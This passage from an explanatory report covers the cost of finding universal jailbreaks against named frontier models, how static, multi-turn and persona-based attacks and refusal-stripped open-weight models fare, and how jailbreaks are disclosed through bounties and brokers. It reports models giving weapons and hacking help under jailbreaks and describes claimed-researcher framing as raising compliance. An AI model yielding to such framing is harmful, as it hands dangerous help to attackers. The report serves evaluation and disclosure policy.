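The redundancy factor corrects for near-copies. The overlap between two jailbreaks is the number of blocks they share divided by the number of different blocks in the pair, ignoring any block that every combination uses. A jailbreak made of blocks A, B and C and another made of B, C and D share two of four blocks, so their overlap is 0.5. For n equally good jailbreaks with the same overlap r between every pair, the method gives

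effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Ten jailbreaks with an overlap of 0.5 count as about 1.8 distinct ones (10 / 5.5), so the estimated cost is 5.5 times as high. With no overlap, they would count as ten and the estimated cost would not change.

This correction is debatable, because someone drawing combinations at random from the same pool would find one of ten near-copies just as quickly as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks. The overlap matters more to the developer, since a single patch might stop all ten near-copies but would probably stop only one or two of the unrelated jailbreaks.

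| Corrected cost of one universal jailbreak | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

The ranking of domains by cost depends on how the cost is calculated. By the simple average, cyber was Grok 4.5's cheapest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but after the correction it was the most expensive of the four in which random search succeeded. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been near-copies of one another or may have barely met the threshold. The ranking of models was more consistent, with Grok 4.5 the cheapest to jailbreak and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second cheapest under every setting the researchers tried.

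### What zero finds cost

With no finds, both methods would divide by zero, so the researchers use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked on Claude Fable 5. The chance of seeing no success in 1,000 random draws would be

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent.

If 1,000 attempts all fail, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 would work. The researchers had no successes to put into their formula, so they use this limit instead and get a lower bound of about $14,200.

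The bound applies to the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the average were exactly $14,200, someone who spent a tenth of that would have roughly a one in ten chance of success.

The dollar figure is also less precise than it looks. It is the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing, even though the models' prices differ, and it doesn't change if an attacker skips the cheap first check. The whole random search on Grok 4.5 seems to have cost about $3,700, which would support a much lower figure for biology. The safer conclusion is that random search works far less often on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol than on the other two models.

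### How experts could still get through

The AI Security Institute's experts had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol within hours during testing before its launch, while FAR.AI found none a few weeks later. Both results can be right because the two teams attacked differently. FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance, and even its expert did not tune the 500 combinations to any one model. The Institute's testers could change their attacks after each failure.

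Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks because each needs its own search against the live model, which would have been too expensive to repeat across so many combinations and requests. They expect dynamic attacks to do better against the strongest models, where static ones tend to stop making progress.

Random sampling can also miss a large number of working jailbreaks if they make up a small share of the possible combinations. If 10,000 of the 100 million possible combinations worked on Claude Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about nine times in ten.

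Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks with attacks over several turns on 15 closed models. With several turns, the success rate rose from 2.2 to 11.2 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.7 to 24.7 per cent on GPT-5.4. On three Amazon models, however, the longer attacks succeeded less often than the single messages. Cisco sells security products for AI, which gives it a reason to stress the remaining weaknesses.

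According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan similarly found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, the most heavily defended subjects, weaken under sustained pressure.

FAR.AI therefore treats its test as a low bar. It published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which a model meets if no known or easily discovered version of these static jailbreaks can reliably get usable help from it in the five domains. A model can pass and still be insecure, but a failure means that its developer has not matched defences that competitors already use and have described publicly. Timm and colleagues recommend layered safeguards, including monitors that read the model's reasoning, and attribute the strength of the two best models to more than a year of work on such layers.

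Models can get better at passing a fixed test without becoming much safer. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses, and a second round with the same 1,500 combinations would partly measure whether they had patched those combinations. New combinations of the same blocks would better test whether they had patched the underlying mechanisms. FAR.AI has promised to update the leaderboard as companies release new models, but by 9 November 2026 it had apparently not announced a second edition.

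### Copied wording and borrowed mechanisms

Timm and colleagues mostly rewrote public prompts because they assumed developers had patched the originals, so their leaderboard tests known mechanisms more than exact wording. The hundreds of jailbreaks found on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that many of these mechanisms still work on those models when reworded. The researchers did not compare the rewritten prompts with the originals, so the results don't show whether the originals would have failed.

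*Adversarial Poetry and the Efficacy of AI Guardrails*, from the security company F5, comes closer to that comparison. It reports that models resisted public collections of attacks much better than new variations that F5's researchers generated. It also reports that, in a test of separate safety classifiers, one of the strongest detected about 91 per cent of harmful prompts from public benchmarks but only 34 per cent of prompts that were new to it. F5 sells protection against such attacks, so independent confirmation would be useful, but the result fits what Shen and colleagues and Peng and colleagues found with older models.

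*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on every harmful request tried on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both models are open-weight, but the tests used the online service run by their Chinese developer, DeepSeek, which could have added a filter for the known text. Popular prompts are therefore more likely to stop working at some companies than at others.

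### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June and Grok 4.5 two weeks later. Ten expert-designed combinations were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker, and random search found more universal jailbreaks for it overall.

The fall in biology is unlikely to be due to chance, and the same graders scored both models. However, the ten jailbreaks may have shared a few blocks, so a single change could have stopped them all. Some may also still work on many biology requests without reaching 75 per cent.

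SpaceXAI seems to have patched Grok for biology without training it to resist the jailbreak techniques themselves. Such training should have made the techniques less effective for requests about explosives or hacking too. The filters on Grok 4.5 also suggest a focus on biology, since they blocked most plain requests about it and none about explosives or cyberattacks. When a developer patches only one subject, public techniques remain useful for others.

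Grok may have improved more broadly since then. F5 Labs, F5's research group, tests models against common attacks and publishes a security index in which safer models score higher. F5 Labs (2026) scored Grok 4.3 at 16.25 in July, the lowest of the latest flagship models, while Claude Sonnet 5 led with 93.08. In a later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* gives the newer Grok 4.7 a score of 93.31, the third highest. A rise that large suggests real work on defenses against known attacks, but it is weak evidence of resistance to attacks that adapt to the model.

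### A terrorist and a researcher ask the same question

Tech Against Terrorism tested many more models than FAR.AI but used a looser definition of failure. The National reports that the group sent each of 134 models 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack would need answered. The group judged that 81 models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and the remaining two passed provisionally.

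These totals sound worse than FAR.AI's results partly because a model could apparently fail by giving a single useful answer. If a model answers just 0.5 per cent of harmful requests, independently of one another, its chance of answering at least one of 627 is

1 − 0.995⁶²⁷ ≈ 96 per cent.

So a model could fail this test and still refuse nearly everything. The total also depends on which models the group chose, since many less prominent ones have few safeguards. The test is good evidence that harmful answers are available somewhere, but it provides little evidence of how easily someone could get a series of them from a particular model.

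The group also varied who the user claimed to be. Users who said they were terrorists planning an atrocity got a usable answer just under 2 per cent of the time, compared with 16.9 per cent for those who said they were safety researchers. Adam Hadley, the group's founder, argues that a model that behaves this way has become polite rather than safe.

Some difference is reasonable, because most people who say they are safety researchers are telling the truth. But anyone can make that claim, and a model cannot check it. Blocking the phrase would inconvenience real researchers and not stop someone who claimed to be a doctor or a novelist. A developer could instead judge requests by their content and give verified researchers separate access.

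### Copies that no patch can reach

Tech Against Terrorism considered modified open-weight models an even greater danger. It tested 13 "abliterated" models, which need no jailbreak because their makers altered the parameters to remove refusals. All 13 failed. Its researchers said people could strip the safety measures from leading models within three days.

A company can patch a closed model because every request passes through its computers. It can add a filter overnight, and users cannot go back to the unfiltered version. A downloaded open-weight model can run on the user's own machine without any connection to the developer. The developer can publish a safer version, but it cannot delete the old copies or make anyone replace them.

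The exact wording of a jailbreak for one version of an open-weight model can therefore keep working indefinitely on existing copies of that version. A patch can still protect people who use the model through the developer's website or a hosting company that chooses to install it. Tech Against Terrorism wants companies to keep modified copies that fail an independent test out of search results and app stores, and to verify people's identity before giving them access. That would make such copies harder to find but would not affect copies people already have.

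In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model complied with 0.3 per cent of harmful requests when asked directly, and with up to 99.4 per cent when they used one short, reusable jailbreak.

How much this matters depends on what the model can do once its safeguards fail. A joint British and American evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, found that safeguards did not stop an earlier model, Kimi K3, from helping to develop software exploits. But Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5.

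Since developers cannot patch a model after people download it, some try to make it less dangerous before release. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own cybersecurity test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without this and other precautions. Nobody outside Moonshot had verified those figures, and the restricted model still outperformed its predecessor. Removing data has an advantage over refusal training because a jailbreak cannot draw out skills the model never learned. Someone with the parameters could train the model on the missing material, but that takes far more work than copying a prompt.

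## 2025–2026: who hears about a new jailbreak

A developer can patch a closed model quickly, but only if it knows about the jailbreak. Testers under contract report what they find to whoever hired them. Anyone else who finds a jailbreak can post it online, submit it for a reward, email the developer, sell it or keep it private. That choice affects who can misuse the jailbreak before the developer fixes it and whether the public ever hears of it.

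### Posting it online

A public post reaches the developer and would-be attackers at the same time. In their August 2026 essay on disclosure, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, write that many jailbreakers still publish their finds on X. They think some do so for attention, and others to retaliate against a company or force a quick fix.

A post may not lead to a fix if the developer denies there is anything to fix. In June 2026 the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have got useful information about explosives, chemistry and hacking out of Claude Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Outsiders had little basis for deciding who was right, because screenshots can show that a model answered but rarely show whether the answer gave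 an attacker more help than a search engine would.

### Submitting it for a reward

As of August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). That month, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It later offered up to $25,000 for breaking a new version of its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its maximum is now $35,000. OpenAI offered $25,000 in July 2025 and doubled the reward a year later.

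Rewards may have risen because universal jailbreaks are harder to find. But a jailbreak of a more capable model could also do more harm, which makes an early report worth more to the developer. OpenAI has also reduced the number of questions a winner must get the model to answer, from ten on biology and chemistry in 2025 to five on biology by April 2026.

In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, the prize money came to about $15 per hour of work, and four people received all of it. Money alone probably does not explain why the others took part.

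OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes have similar terms. OpenAI (2026) made its programme permanent in July and does not seem to have announced any later change. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* gives the fuller confidentiality terms from April. Anthropic's rules are in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Anthropic also opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the US government restricted the model. Anthropic says only that researchers can submit potential jailbreaks for review, so the other details in the table come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

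| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Approved applicants | Approved applicants | Anyone |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| Confidentiality agreement | Covers prompts, answers, findings and messages | Covers jailbreaks, even after a fix | None |
| Who grades reports | OpenAI | Anthropic, using an internal rubric | Anthropic |
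| Right to publish | None stated | Only with Anthropic's consent | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Right to tell other developers | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

Both paid programmes now test only biology, although people often call them CBRN bounties. Someone whose method worked on chemical weapons but failed on biology would not qualify for the full reward. FAR.AI found many such methods on two weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

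Under its April terms, OpenAI offered the full $25,000 only to the first person to answer all five questions with one prompt. A second person with a different jailbreak had less reason to report it. Anthropic avoids this problem by paying for each novel universal jailbreak.

Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may tell people that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to describe a jailbreak, the test questions or the classifiers. This restriction has no end date. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely.

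The developer has a strong incentive to fix a jailbreak it has just paid for, but neither company commits in its terms to a fix or a deadline. The public learns only what the company chooses to release, such as counts of successful attacks in Anthropic's papers on its classifiers.

### Who decides whether it counts

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade the reports themselves, using criteria that outsiders cannot see. A company looks better if it can say nobody found a universal jailbreak, so it has a reason to grade strictly. Anthropic says it judges reports at its sole discretion, on a sliding scale for detail and accuracy.

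Under the essay's proposal, developers would publish a rubric detailed enough for a biologist or security expert to apply. Researchers could appeal to an independent expert, and a company's leaders would have to approve overruling that expert. The company would also publish how often it overruled experts.

Publishing the rubric could help people exploit the grading, as many of the best reports in Anthropic's first bounty did. But Anthropic later gave testers sample questions with the marking scheme, so it evidently thought some openness was worth the risk. Allowing appeals to an outside expert would not require publishing the answers to every question.

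### Testers under contract

Companies and governments also hire experts to look for jailbreaks, often before a model's release. FAR.AI, for example, tests models for OpenAI before release and for the European Union's AI Office afterwards. The developer usually learns of these jailbreaks early enough to act before the public can use the model, as OpenAI did with those the AI Security Institute reported in GPT-5.6.

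A private report can also protect later models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes regression testing, in which the company checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds do not work on the new model. Outsiders cannot see which reports went into those tests, so if they find the new model harder to break, they cannot tell which reports helped.

### Emailing a company that offers no reward

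*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws. Companies accepted reports of jailbreaks in only 27 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for model extraction (copying a model or its abilities without permission).

The 27 per cent seems to be a share of the policies that address jailbreaks. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws, so the figure must be based on a small number of companies. Many of the 264 companies also sell tools for data science or programming, so the overall results are a poor guide to the leading chat models. Among companies that provide their own models, only 8 per cent had no way to report a flaw.

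Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents. Most of the incidents involved harmful or unsafe content, which was the kind of problem companies were least willing to hear about. The companies concentrated instead on technical flaws such as unauthorised access to data.

Anthropic's general bug bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, but the company asks people to email reports of them with enough detail to reproduce them. For security bugs, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and offers legal protection for good-faith research. It also recognises researchers' right to publish once they have agreed the timing. It is unclear whether any of these terms apply to emailed jailbreaks.

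OpenAI (2026) likewise excludes jailbreaks from its public Safety Bug Bounty and directs jailbreakers to its private campaigns. The public bounty covers problems such as attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, and OpenAI may also reward other flaws that could directly harm users if there is a specific fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers outside the bounty programs have no safe way to disclose a CBRN jailbreak directly to developers. Anthropic does accept reports by email, but it doesn't clearly promise a reply. Seeking harmful answers also breaks the companies' usage rules, so people who report a jailbreak may be admitting to a violation that could lose them their accounts. The complaint is fair if safe disclosure has to include protection from that.

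The essay reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Its two authors tried Google's alternatives, a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting unlawful content. Both let a user complain about an answer, but neither had a place to describe the jailbreak that produced it, and the button gave no acknowledgement.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, at the address its bounty policy gives for problems with its models. He says he attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Someone at xAI may still have read the email or used it to improve the safeguards.

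The essay suggests that fear of lawsuits could explain such silence. If a company records a danger and then fails to fix it, a victim's lawyers could use the record to show negligence. This is plausible, but the essay gives no direct evidence that it happened at xAI, and an overloaded or badly organised safety team would produce the same result.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026, according to Gleave and Barton-Cooper. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The category covers far more than jailbreak reports, which may be why Google scored as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for such reports.

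### Whether a report leads to a fix

Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". OpenAI gave a similar reason in an older policy on the bounty platform Bugcrowd. It said that safety problems, including DAN and related prompts, were not discrete bugs that it could directly fix, and it asked people to submit them through a separate form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model.

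Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Rapid Response study supports this claim, though its conditions favoured the defence. Google could still be right that removing the underlying weakness takes years, since a developer can quickly block one family of attacks in the meantime.

Google's reason is also a better argument against paying for jailbreaks than against accepting reports of them. A company that pays bounties has to define what counts as a separate bug, which is difficult when hundreds of prompts exploit the same weakness, but it can accept reports of dangerous methods without doing so. OpenAI now pays for universal jailbreaks in biology, so it no longer treats this difficulty as enough reason to refuse payment for the most serious ones.

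### How long to keep it secret

A public jailbreak could help an attacker while the developer is still training a new classifier, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept secrecy before a fix. They would let confidentiality agreements cover harmful answers and complete prompts, but would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other developers whose models have the same weakness.

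Companies have a stronger case for lasting secrecy about jailbreaks than about ordinary software flaws. A software update removes a flaw from every computer that installs it, but a patched jailbreak may still work if it is reworded, or if it is used on a rival's model or an old copy of an open-weight model. Publishing the full prompt could therefore help attackers long after the first company has patched its own model.

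This is a reason to withhold the prompt, but not to withhold how many jailbreaks testers found, how serious they were or how long the fixes took. It is also a reason to warn other developers, but the bounty agreements do not make clear whether participants may do so. The essay describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum that lets the forum's members share information about jailbreaks, but outsiders do not know how much they use it.

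Confidentiality agreements may also discourage people from reporting at all. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one to tell a company about its own flaws, especially when the company may not pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar complaints from Hacker News users about OpenAI's biology bounty, though a few forum comments are not enough to estimate how many capable testers stay away.

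Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a developer can accept jailbreak reports without making the people who submit them stay silent forever. The two authors think the company was more open about cyber than biology because the government had pressured it over Fable 5. But software defenders also have a long practice of sharing flaws so that others can fix them, while a published route to a biological weapon would be harder to defend against. That difference justifies stricter rules on publishing details in biology, but hardly a ban on mentioning that a jailbreak existed.

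### Selling it or keeping it

Someone who finds a jailbreak can also sell it to an intermediary. Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, runs a bounty programme, 0DIN, that accepts flaws in many companies' models. It pays between $500 and $15,000, although 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists only $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails. This is far below the top rewards for biology, but the jailbreak does not have to make a model answer a set of weapons questions.

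0DIN asks for a short description first and says within three business days whether it is interested. It then takes about two weeks to check the full report. After agreeing on terms with the finder, it tries to contact the developer, which can choose to receive the details. The finder must not disclose the flaw until 0DIN publishes it.

When a developer responds to a report of a flaw in an application, 0DIN waits up to 120 days before publishing it. It sets no such limit for flaws in models, which it publishes only after deciding that they no longer seriously affect mainstream models. The most persistent jailbreaks could therefore stay secret longest. 0DIN also earns money from the delay, because its *Public Disclosures* advertises hundreds of days of early access for paying customers.

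Companies of this kind existed in software security long before chatbots. Mozilla's *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility* dates the first bounty covering security flaws in any vendor's products to 2002. Such a bounty gives finders a legal buyer when the developer will not pay.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher with no legitimate, well-paid channel could sell a jailbreak on a black market. People who want to use a jailbreak themselves have even less reason to reveal it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has trained members to jailbreak models. Developers are unlikely to fix a jailbreak that is kept secret unless they notice the misuse themselves.

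### Why public posts are a poor measure

Suppose people find 100 jailbreaks one year and post half of them, then find 150 the next year and post a fifth. The number of public jailbreaks falls from 50 to 30, even though people found 50% more. Bounties and confidentiality agreements could cause such a fall, as could researchers deciding that a method is too dangerous to publish. Account bans can also keep jailbreaks out of public view, if people stay quiet to protect their accounts. But bans can reduce the number found as well, since someone who loses an account has fewer chances to search.

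0DIN lists 92 public reports and 767 that only customers can see, so 89 per cent are hidden. These totals may include flaws other than jailbreaks, and because 0DIN sells access, its hidden share is higher than it might be elsewhere. The public total also rises when 0DIN decides that a flaw no longer matters, so a burst of new entries could mean that developers had patched more jailbreaks, even if people were finding them at the same rate.

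0DIN also runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model, according to *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026). It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, where the government's order cut the test short.

Like Huang and colleagues' re-tests, the fall is better evidence that old jailbreaks stop working than that new ones are scarce. 0DIN accepts a jailbreak into the catalogue only if it works on the latest generation of models at the time, and nobody had yet had a chance to add any found by attacking Fable.

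0DIN sells a tool for this kind of testing, and Hall does not give the size of the catalogue at each test. Hall also attributes the suspension of Fable to Pliny's viral post, while Anthropic and Moussouris describe a report by Amazon researchers. That disagreement does not affect the counts, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat them.

No one seems to have published a regular count of public jailbreaks across the main forums and social networks since Shen and colleagues stopped collecting them in December 2023. No leading developer appears to publish how long it takes to fix reported jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the speed of companies' responses opaque. Fable's emergency patch in June is a rare example of a fix with a public date.

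### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive jailbreaks on behalf of all developers. A researcher would submit a method once, after an identity check. The clearing house would grade it against a common standard, with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would then have a limited period to fix the vulnerability before the researcher could publish an account of the method.

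The clearing house would also pay researchers from a fund financed by the developers, and publish aggregate figures on the number and severity of jailbreaks and how long each model's developer took to fix them. Readers could use those figures to check whether reports fell when public posts did.

The proposal borrows from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has received reports of software flaws since 1988 and coordinates fixes between companies. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Gleave and Barton-Cooper describe it as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to take part. It gives researchers a shared way to report flaws, but it cannot make a company reply or patch anything.

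A clearing house would hold many working jailbreaks in one place, making it an attractive target for thieves. It would also need a rule for when a jailbreak counts as fixed. If blocking the exact wording were enough, a company could report a fix within a day while an easy rewording still worked. If the company had to block the whole mechanism, some jailbreaks might never count as fixed, and the researcher could be left waiting indefinitely to publish. Letting researchers publish after a set deadline would avoid that wait. They would withhold the full prompt and describe the mechanism only in general terms, though a skilled reader might still be able to reconstruct the attack.
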